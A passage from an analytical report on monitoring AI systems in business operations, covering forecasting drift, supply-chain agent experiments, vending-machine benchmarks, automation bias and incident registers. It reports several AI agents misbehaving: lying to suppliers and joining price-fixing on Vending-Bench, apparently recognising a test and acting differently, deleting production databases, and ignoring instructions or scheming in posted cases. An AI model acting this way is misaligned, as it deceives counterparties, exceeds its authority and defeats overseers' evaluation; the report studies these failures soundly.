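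Zillow can overpay even if its model is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half the model's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three quarters of the houses Zillow buys are overpriced. Its average overpayment is 2.5%, more than the two points Zillow allowed itself. If the errors grow to 8%, the average overpayment is 4%. A test on past sales would miss this effect because it would also include houses whose owners would have rejected the offer.

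Renovation delays could have made forecasting harder. If a house waits an extra three months for repairs, a forecast meant for three to six months ahead has to hold for six to nine. The investors allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates and the scope of their jobs, and that many then took on less of its work. Zillow reported a shortage of capacity for renovating and reselling homes but did not attribute it to these cuts.

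Zillow also said the business would need too much capital, so the closure was partly a commercial decision, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The Real Deal (2022) reports an eventual loss of $880 million and an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If houses take four months to resell, a company that starts overpaying while buying 5,000 a month will own about 20,000 overpriced houses before it sells the first one. To notice sooner, it has to watch earlier signs, such as the share of owners who accept its offers. Zillow told investors that its surge in purchases in 2021 came from better pricing models and strong demand, but offers that were too high would probably have caused one too.

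Some outcomes never appear in the data because the prediction changed what people did. Suppose a model predicts sales of 100 units and the warehouse stocks exactly 100, but customers want 150. The warehouse records 100 sales, so the forecast looks perfect. If the deployer retrains the model on those records, it will predict 100 again. To find out what customers wanted, the warehouse has to record when each product ran out, or overstock a few products chosen at random.

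Good maintenance can make a model that predicts equipment failures look less accurate than it is. If the model predicts that a generator will fail and engineers replace the worn part, the generator keeps running and the warning looks like a false alarm. Ignoring some warnings at random would show how often they are correct, but it might be dangerous. Examining the replaced parts is safer and gives much of the same information.

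When a new model replaces an old one, the deployer can run both for a while, as the four health systems did with Epic's models. Both are then tested on the same patients, orders or weather, so a difference in accuracy comes from the models and not from an easier month. The comparison still depends on reliable data about outcomes. If staff act only on the new model's warnings and prevent the problems it predicted, those warnings will be counted as false alarms.

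### Alarms that nobody owns

A monitoring system can detect drift and still be of no use if staff ignore its alarms. Suppose a deployer monitors 40 inputs separately, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the alarms are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on about one day in three. Staff will soon stop paying attention to them, much as Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 e-mails about its router.

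Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, list alert fatigue and undetected drift among the typical failures of monitoring. Their account is conceptual and does not measure how often either occurs. Raising the alert threshold to reduce fatigue makes undetected drift more likely. Deployers can avoid some of this trade-off by setting different thresholds for different responses. For example, an index above 0.1 might go into a weekly report, while two weeks of forecast errors above an agreed limit would require a named person to switch to the fallback.

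### Counting silent failures

In *Evaluation Blindness*, independent researcher Bajaj (2026) tries to measure how often monitoring misses a failure. Evaluation blindness means that a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj distinguishes failures that an available but unused monitor would have caught from those that no available signal could reveal. By this distinction, a missing check on forecast errors is a gap the deployer can close. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, however, the inputs will not show it, and the deployer has to wait for outcomes or find another signal.

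The paper's abstract refers to 50 "real-world production incidents", but only 36 come from public sources. Bajaj constructed the other 14 by combining patterns from anonymised companies. These 14 consist of three failures in connecting a model to other software, three infrastructure failures, two cases of drift and all six of the paper's operational failures, such as missing alarms and alarms that reach the wrong team. The paper therefore contains no documented case of a purely operational failure, although such failures may be common inside companies.

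Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alarm went off and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of those 19 were failures of the measurement system itself, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31 (45%). Only four of the public incidents involved drift, two of them silent, which is far too few to estimate a rate. The median time to detect those four was 120 hours, compared with two hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for measurement failures.

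The paper has other weaknesses. It treats Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, as an AI failure. It says that composites do not affect its frequency claims, but its severity figures for public incidents appear to include them. For example, it rates 71% of the four public infrastructure failures as serious, which is impossible with four cases but matches five out of seven with the three composites included. A second expert agreed with Bajaj's categories for all 20 sampled incidents but did not check which incidents were silent.

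Even a perfect count of public incidents would not show what share of failures are silent in practice. The count would exclude failures that nobody ever notices, which suggests 53% is too low. But courts and journalists also have little reason to record a failure that an alarm caught within minutes, which suggests 53% is too high.

### When the supplier changes the model

A model's behavior can also change suddenly when the deployer has altered nothing, because many suppliers host the model and can update it themselves. Bajaj gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which developers reported in March 2023 was following instructions differently and writing code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to the paper, developers learned of the change from one another on internet forums after about 168 hours. OpenAI released GPT-4 only that month, so the date and the detection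 time need better evidence.

Ordinary service alarms are unlikely to catch such a change, because the model still answers quickly and without error messages. A deployer can catch it by sending the model the same 200 questions every night and checking its answers against known correct ones. If the number of correct answers drops from 190 to 170 overnight, a change in customers' questions cannot be the cause, because the test questions stayed the same. The deployer can then ask the supplier what changed, or go back to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one.

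The fixed questions will not detect changes in the deployer's own business. If an airline changes its refund rules and nobody updates the test answers, a chatbot that still gives the old rules will keep scoring 190. The deployer also needs someone who knows the current rules to read a regular sample of real conversations.

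## Controlled experiments: agents running a supply chain and people checking AI

When a warehouse runs short of stock, its managers can't easily tell whether the AI agent, the weather or bad luck caused the shortage, because they can't repeat the month. In an experiment, researchers can run the same month 30 times and change one thing. Some researchers have let AI agents run a simulated supply chain or a small shop. Others have given people AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and counted how often people accepted them.

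### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

The beer distribution game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. They pay storage costs and a penalty for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to one another, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

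Orders usually swing more widely the further a player is from the customer, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. For example, in a simplified game without delays, each player wants to hold one week's worth of stock and expects the latest orders to continue. Customers who used to buy 4 barrels a week start buying 8. The retailer orders 8 to replace what it sold and 4 more to raise its stock, so the wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 12 and reacts in the same way.

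| Barrels ordered | Before | Week of the rise | Week after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Factory | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Every player follows a sensible rule, yet the factory brews 68 barrels one week and none the next. Delays make these swings worse because players forget about beer already on its way and order it again. They also panic and hoard, as *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes.

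### Three models, 30 games each

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents built on the same language model. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times. Customers bought 4 barrels a week at first and 8 from the fifth week. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its average.

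| Model | Average cost | Most expensive game | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The researchers compared these costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-5 mini's average was 33% lower than the students' and Qwen-3 4B's was 77% lower. These percentages are only approximate, because they imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. By either average, GPT-5 mini's most expensive game cost more than the average student team's, and Qwen-3 4B's most expensive game cost less than half the student average.

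Older models did much worse. Supply chains run by GPT-4o mini cost roughly twice as much as those run by the students, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The three models in the table date from 2025, so current models may do better.

Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers, since earlier studies cited by Long and colleagues found that both groups play the game about equally well. But people are known to overreact, so outperforming them is easier than outperforming a standard inventory formula, which a company choosing an ordering system would also consider. Such a formula costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time.

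### Why the same agent orders differently

Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much orders vary from week to week within one game. The agent bullwhip compares how much the order for the same week varies between identical games. If q(k,t) is the order from level k of the chain in week t, the researchers calculate

Ψ = Var[q(k,t)] / Var[q(k−1,t)],

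where both variances are taken across games and level k−1 is one step closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means that the agents' inconsistency grows as orders move up the chain. With Qwen-3 4B, retailers' orders barely varied between games, but those of distributors and factories varied widely. The variation also grew from week to week, because an unusual early order changed the stock levels on which later orders depended.

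The researchers then fixed customer demand at 4 barrels every week, but orders still varied. A one-line program that copies its customer's last order would have ordered 4 barrels every week at every level, so the variation must have come from the agents.

The researchers had Qwen-3 4B answer 10 or even 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but expensive outliers remained. They conclude that the model had no stable rule for ordering and kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog.

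A short trial can easily miss this kind of failure. If one run in ten is very expensive, three trial runs will all look fine 73% of the time. With 30 runs, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 4%.

### Limits, information and training

Giving each agent a fixed budget reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It stopped agents that had run out of beer from placing enormous orders. For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues report a 3% saving in one part of the paper and 22% in another, where the budget also cut the cost of the worst game by 45%. In that test, they set the limit at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A deployer has to estimate demand, and too tight a limit will block large orders when customers do want more.

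Another change, telling all the agents what customers were buying that week, cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. But when the agents also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility, the newer models did worse than with the current figure alone. Information about stock levels also often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to respond differently to stock information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing it reduced the swings in human players' orders. A deployer therefore can't assume that reports that help its human planners will also help an agent.

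Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games helped most. The model played groups of games, and the training made it more likely to make the choices that led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst game fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The demand patterns in training differed from the one in the test, so the model hadn't just memorised the right orders.

When the researchers trained a separate model for each role, costs were higher than with no training at all. They attribute this partly to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain. However, their most successful version also rewarded each role for reducing its own costs, and differed mainly in training one model on the experience of all four roles. The result is therefore better evidence for pooling experience than for rewarding agents according to total cost. Separate companies would have to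 share data to do either.

### A year with a vending machine

In the beer game, an agent only decides how much to order each week. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created a broader test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily charge continued, it sent an e-mail objecting to "unauthorized fees".

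Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the business harder to run. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs also added better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

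Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with about $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By 24 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure doesn't come from people playing the game. Astra's average is about a quarter of that estimate.

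Newer models from the same developer don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, but its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged $9,235. The difference may be due to chance, because Andon Labs ran each model only five or six times and gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5.

The models' conduct also changed between versions in ways the score didn't reflect. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol invented a competing quote and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other agents. Opus 5.5 rejected price-fixing about 30 times, but it lied about what it had paid. In one run, it lowered its real purchase prices by about a fifth and told a new supplier they were its previous distributor's prices.

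The instructions encouraged this by telling agents that only their final bank balance counted. A real company would be held responsible for such e-mails, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot. A deployer that tested a model update only on profit could replace an honest agent with a dishonest one without noticing. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a similar test, argues more generally that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

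An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a test of running a simulated vending machine. The model wrote that it remembered the paper about the test, including how the simulation calculates sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap, bargained weakly, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may underestimate how well it would run a real machine, but its caution might also disappear once it was spending real money.

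### A real shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, while people restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It also once claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

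The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop's loss-making weeks mostly stopped. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and its stock records always showed what it had paid. It also had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase.

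Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so the generosity mostly moved from discounts to refunds. The agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

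Staff also confused the agents about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that a staff member had become the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. Wall Street Journal reporters also tested versions of the system, and Futurism reports that Claude ordered them a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

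Project Vend is more of a demonstration than a controlled experiment. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and its employees gradually tired of asking for discounts. Any of these changes could have improved the results. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have had to run several shops at once with different combinations of model, tools and instructions. This is easy in a simulation, but running several shops in an office would be expensive.

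### People who accept wrong answers

Andon Labs' staff could read almost every customer conversation because the company had few machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). They couldn't keep up with everything else the agents wrote and did, so they used other language models to look for problems. Larger deployers have to decide what people should check and how much they can expect them to catch.

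People often rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Most of the experiments here measure how often people follow wrong advice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

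Recent studies find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Experts didn't give in more often under time pressure, but when they did give in, their errors were larger than without it.

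*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a trial with eight pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the pathologists were misled into adopting its error in 12 of those (10%). Overall, they were more accurate with the AI than without it, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented.

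Other clinicians did worse with AI on cases where its predictions were inaccurate. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), they chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% with the AI. When the system withheld its less certain predictions, they were right 55% of the time. But withholding predictions led clinicians to miss more cases that needed attention, possibly because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

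### Whether better AI makes reviewers careless

If Bainbridge's argument about operators applies to reviewers, they will probably become less careful when an AI system is rarely wrong. But the radiologists, who saw wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, accepted far more of them than the pathologists, whose AI was wrong 2.3% of the time. This comparison can't settle the question because the tasks, participants and kinds of error were all different.

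A proper test would give two similar groups the same 20 wrong answers, hidden among 100 answers for one group and 2,000 for the other. Both groups would also need the same amount of work, to rule out tiredness. If the second group then caught fewer of the wrong answers, the rarity of errors would be a likely cause.

Better AI may leave fewer mistakes even if it makes reviewers careless. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and reviewers miss 20% of them, so they catch 80 and 20 get through. If a better model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and reviewers miss 60% of them, they catch only 8, but just 12 get through.

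The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An approval screen with one button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" will probably lead people to accept some recommendations they should reject. Requiring the same short explanation for both would remove the difference in effort, but it would slow down every decision.

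### From the laboratory to operations

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs.

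Online workers are a poor model for pathologists, but they may resemble warehouse reviewers who have 72 seconds to approve each change. An experiment without career consequences can't measure how the reviewers' jobs affect the care they take. They could be more careful because they might have to explain a bad order to their manager, or less careful if managers complain about delays more often than about mistakes.

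The researchers' choice of errors also affects the results. If three in ten suggestions are wrong, participants may soon become suspicious, whereas real errors may be rare and look ordinary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public, tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked something the AI had missed, a limitation stated in the paper. Knight Capital's staff made a mistake closer to the second kind when they overlooked 97 e-mails about their router.

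Agents in the beer game handle one product with a fixed delivery time. The game leaves out changes such as a wholesaler switching from single bottles to cases of 12, or new packaging that makes stock counts wrong. Vending-Bench includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, but its designers chose those problems in advance, and Claude Fable 5.2 had apparently read about them.

Some results still match what happened in real operations. Software-enforced budgets prevented extreme orders in the beer game, while Knight's account limit prevented nothing because its software didn't enforce it. Anthropic's employees learned to get discounts from Claudius, much as Chaac says delivery drivers learned to take advantage of what Dragontail showed them. The experts who gave up a correct answer because of a wrong AI estimate made a mistake similar to Grigorev's when he approved the command that deleted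 his database.

The beer game and the review trials don't test whether an organisation can stop an agent and carry on without it. They are also too short to measure how quickly people lose skills they no longer use. To study both, researchers could let an agent run all four businesses in the beer game for 12 weeks, then stop it and hand its stock and unfilled orders to students who had only been watching. Comparing these students' costs over the remaining 13 weeks with those of students who had played from the start would give a first estimate of what a poorly practised fallback costs.

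## Incident registers and surveys: how common the failures are

Long and colleagues had each model play the beer game 30 times, so they could calculate how often it did badly. Nobody keeps a similar count for the AI systems that businesses use. Incident registers count reported failures but leave out systems that ran without trouble. Surveys can also reach the owners of trouble-free systems, but they mostly ask people what they know or believe about their employer's precautions.

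### What gets into a register

The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms and near misses. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly press articles. Editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. The newest number was 1697 in late September 2026.

The database is growing faster than it was. It added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Atherton also reports that it added 108 in the three months to January. It added 101 in the three months before that, judging by the range of numbers in Atherton's 2025 roundup.

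Editors number incidents in the order they add them, and they may add an incident years after it happened. Incident 1690, added in September 2026, concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas whose arrest was in the news in 2022. Incident 1691 concerns a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. The number of incidents added in a quarter can therefore rise because the editors were busier, even if AI failures did not increase.

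Few of the newest entries have much to do with business operations. Of five on the front page that September, two were about police officers who used a licence-plate reader to track women, one was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and one was about the Zürich attacker, who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The fifth was a failure in ordinary use, in which an AI note-taking tool at an Australian medical appointment added a false claim about drug use to a patient's record.

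The AI Incident Database has begun to use language models to classify its entries, partly because its maintainers expect more reports than people could sort, and partly to re-sort old entries under new headings. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publish a similar analysis that uses a language model to rate each incident's severity for 13 kinds of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. Better classification can't correct that bias, because the missing incidents were never submitted.

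### News stories sorted by language models

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger register, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which depends far less on human editors. It listed about 19,201 entries on 19 November 2026, roughly eleven times the newest number in the AI Incident Database, but the two registers collect different things.

The OECD defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be disruption of critical infrastructure or harm to health, property, communities, the environment or legal rights. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The total of 19,201 includes both.

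OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news story becomes an entry:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look unrelated to harm. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
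3. The models then classify each article separately. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from the top three articles and adds details such as the industry and the type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

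The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. Even a good classifier would let in many irrelevant stories, because most AI news has nothing to do with harm. Suppose 30 of the day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, and the models catch all 30 but wrongly accept 1% of the other 970. They would add about 40 entries, and about a quarter of those would be mistaken.

It is unclear how many entries the OECD's monitor adds each day. The OECD's description of its method gives around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. An OECD listing from 12 November 2026 put the total at about 18,935, which was 266 more than a week earlier, an average increase of 38 a day. Some of the growth may come from old events, which the OECD has been reclassifying with its newer method.

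The software collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a failure that returns to the news with a lawsuit or an official report may count twice.

The time limit also means that corrections can come too late for the summary, which the model writes when the OECD adds the entry. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes significant data loss, although PocketOS got its data back. It also lists PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, under real estate. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes the loss as permanent, although Lemkin had restored his records himself. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS relies on a single article, PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), but that article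 reports the recovery.

### What one entry can stand for

The monitor's users can filter entries by industry (including energy, logistics and IT infrastructure) and by business function (such as maintenance or procurement). The filtered totals would be a poor measure of operational failures because the entries differ so much.

One entry in the logistics category, from 10 November 2026, concerns China's automated ports. Western officials fear that the technology could be used for surveillance or economic pressure, but nothing had failed. An entry from the day before concerns the European Union's new border-control system, which recognises travellers by their faces and fingerprints. The EU agency responsible for it sued three suppliers after repeated delays and technical failures, and travellers had queued for hours at airports. This case is much closer to a failure in operation, but it is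 unclear from the entry whether the recognition software or ordinary parts of the computer system caused the queues.

In another entry, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from state highways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The model that classified the event labeled it an incident because the cars had endangered workers, although its explanation included the fact that nobody was injured. The OECD defines an event that endangers people without harming them as a hazard, not an incident.

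Of the 16 entries at the top of the list on 19 November, only the Waymo case clearly described an AI system failing while a company used it to run a service. Five others were about cheating in South Korean exams, and two of those mentioned the same tax accountants' exam. Another was an AI researcher's forecast of mass unemployment, and another was a warning about greenhouse gases from data centres not yet built.

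One entry can also contain hundreds of failures. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records a study of nearly 700 cases as a single incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does the same with more than 300 cases from July. A count of entries would give each group of cases the same weight as the deletion of one law professor's lecture notes and syllabus, which has its own entry.

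### Complaints on X

The study of nearly 700 cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that looks for AI failures on social media instead of in the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that newspapers favour stories that are novel, emotional or involve deaths, and so miss many technical failures. Registers built on news reports can also take weeks to add a case.

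The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, used words related to scheming, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI system. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system either does something unwanted or conceals something, but not both. They counted only cases that scored at least five out of nine for strength of evidence, and they merged reports of the same event.

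Researchers found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. That share, 0.4%, isn't a failure rate, because people rarely post screenshots of agents that followed instructions and the search terms selected posts about trouble.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This suggests that more talk about the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. But people were using more agents for longer tasks, and the comparison doesn't account for that. If people gave agents three times as much work, incidents would triple even if the agents behaved as before.

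The same organisation now runs a continuous count, the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one of the milder cases, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so its user could have the place. News of the break-in at Hugging Face in July may have made people more likely to post about their own agents.

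Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, so the observatory is likely to hear about agents that ignore instructions while writing code, as Replit's did. It would probably not hear about a sales forecast that slowly gets worse, because a forecasting model produces no conversation to post and has no goal that could conflict with its owner's. The count covers one kind of failure, and the observatory believes it misses many cases.

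### Twice the count and a fifth of the rate

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents one year and 20 report an incident. The next year, 10,000 companies use them and 40 report one. The number of companies reporting an incident has doubled, but the share has dropped from 2% to 0.4%.

The number of reports also depends on how many failures become public:

reported incidents = systems in use × failures per system × share of failures reported.

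If 10% of the 1,000 systems in use fail in a year and 15% of those failures become public, a register gains 15 entries. If 5% of the 3,000 systems in use the next year fail and 20% of those failures become public, it gains 30. The number of new entries doubles even though each system is half as likely to fail.

Estimates of how many AI systems are in use are rough. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools had been deployed and downloaded by early 2026, but any one of them might run in thousands of companies or never run at all. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If use among large companies grew at the same rate, incidents there would rise by almost half even if reliability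 stayed the same. But the survey figure counts a company that runs ten agents the same as one that runs ten thousand.

The OECD compares its count of AI incidents with the total amount of AI news. The number of incidents is rising, but their share of AI news is stable according to an OECD analysis, or falling according to the monitor's front page. This comparison corrects for the media's growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure how often the systems in use fail. If newspapers published twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall even if AI systems failed as often as before.

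Researchers could use two registers to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose one register lists 60 logistics failures in a year, another lists 90, and 30 are in both. The second register includes half of the first one's cases. If the two collect cases independently, the second probably includes half of all cases, so the total would be about 180. In practice, both registers rely on the news, and a dramatic failure is likely to appear in both, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out failures that companies kept secret.

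Regulators could get a better figure by requiring deployers to report how much they use a system as well as how often it fails. Deployers could report kilometres driven for a driverless taxi and the number of orders for an ordering agent. The choice of unit matters because an agent that makes one serious mistake in 100 orders a year is much less reliable than one that makes two in 100,000, even though the second has twice as many incidents per system.

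Incident counts are still useful to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire, although a company deciding whether to install an agent needs the failure rate. Registers can also show that a particular failure is possible, and one well-documented case is enough to make other deployers check whether their agents can access their backups.

### Who knows how to stop the system

In early 2026, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 people worldwide about AI (ISACA, 2026). The respondents worked in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

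Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to an ISACA commentary on the poll. Another 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The remaining 49% presumably include both respondents whose organisations have no such process and respondents whose organisations have one but don't test it regularly.

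Respondents who answered "don't know" may still work for organisations that have a tested process or can halt an AI system quickly. A privacy specialist may not know how to stop the warehouse scheduler, even though the shift manager does it every month. The poll therefore shows that between 12% and 51% of respondents work for organisations with a tested process, and between 32% and 88% work for organisations that can halt an AI system within an hour. The low end of each range counts none of the "don't know" answers as yes, and the high end counts all of them. Both ranges assume that the other respondents answered correctly.

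The "don't know" answers are still worrying, because many of these people have jobs that involve checking such things. An IT auditor who doesn't know whether a shutdown process exists has probably never seen a test of it. A procedure is also of little use during an incident if the people on duty haven't heard of it. But the poll results don't distinguish these cases from the privacy specialist's.

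The question's one-hour limit is also generous. Knight Capital would have been among the 32% who can act within an hour, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage in seconds. "An AI system" could mean a chatbot that anyone can switch off or an agent with orders open at a dozen wholesalers, and an organisation may have both. The question is about security incidents, so a respondent who knows how to disconnect a hacked system might not know who would switch off a forecast that had become inaccurate.

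ISACA published separate results for Europe, from 681 people who answered between 6 and 22 February. These results come from the same poll as the global ones, so they aren't an independent check on them.

| Answer | Global (over 3,400) | Europe (681) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system | 56% | 59% |
| Could halt it within a stated time | 32% (60 minutes) | 21% (30 minutes) |
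| The board or executives would be responsible for harm | 28% | 38% |
| Don't know who would be responsible | 20% | 20% |
| People approve most AI actions beforehand | 36% | 40% |
| People review some decisions afterwards | 26% | 26% |

The three-point difference in the first row means little. Even if ISACA had picked its European respondents at random, their 59% would have a margin of error of almost four points. The second row compares different time limits, so it doesn't show that Europeans are slower.

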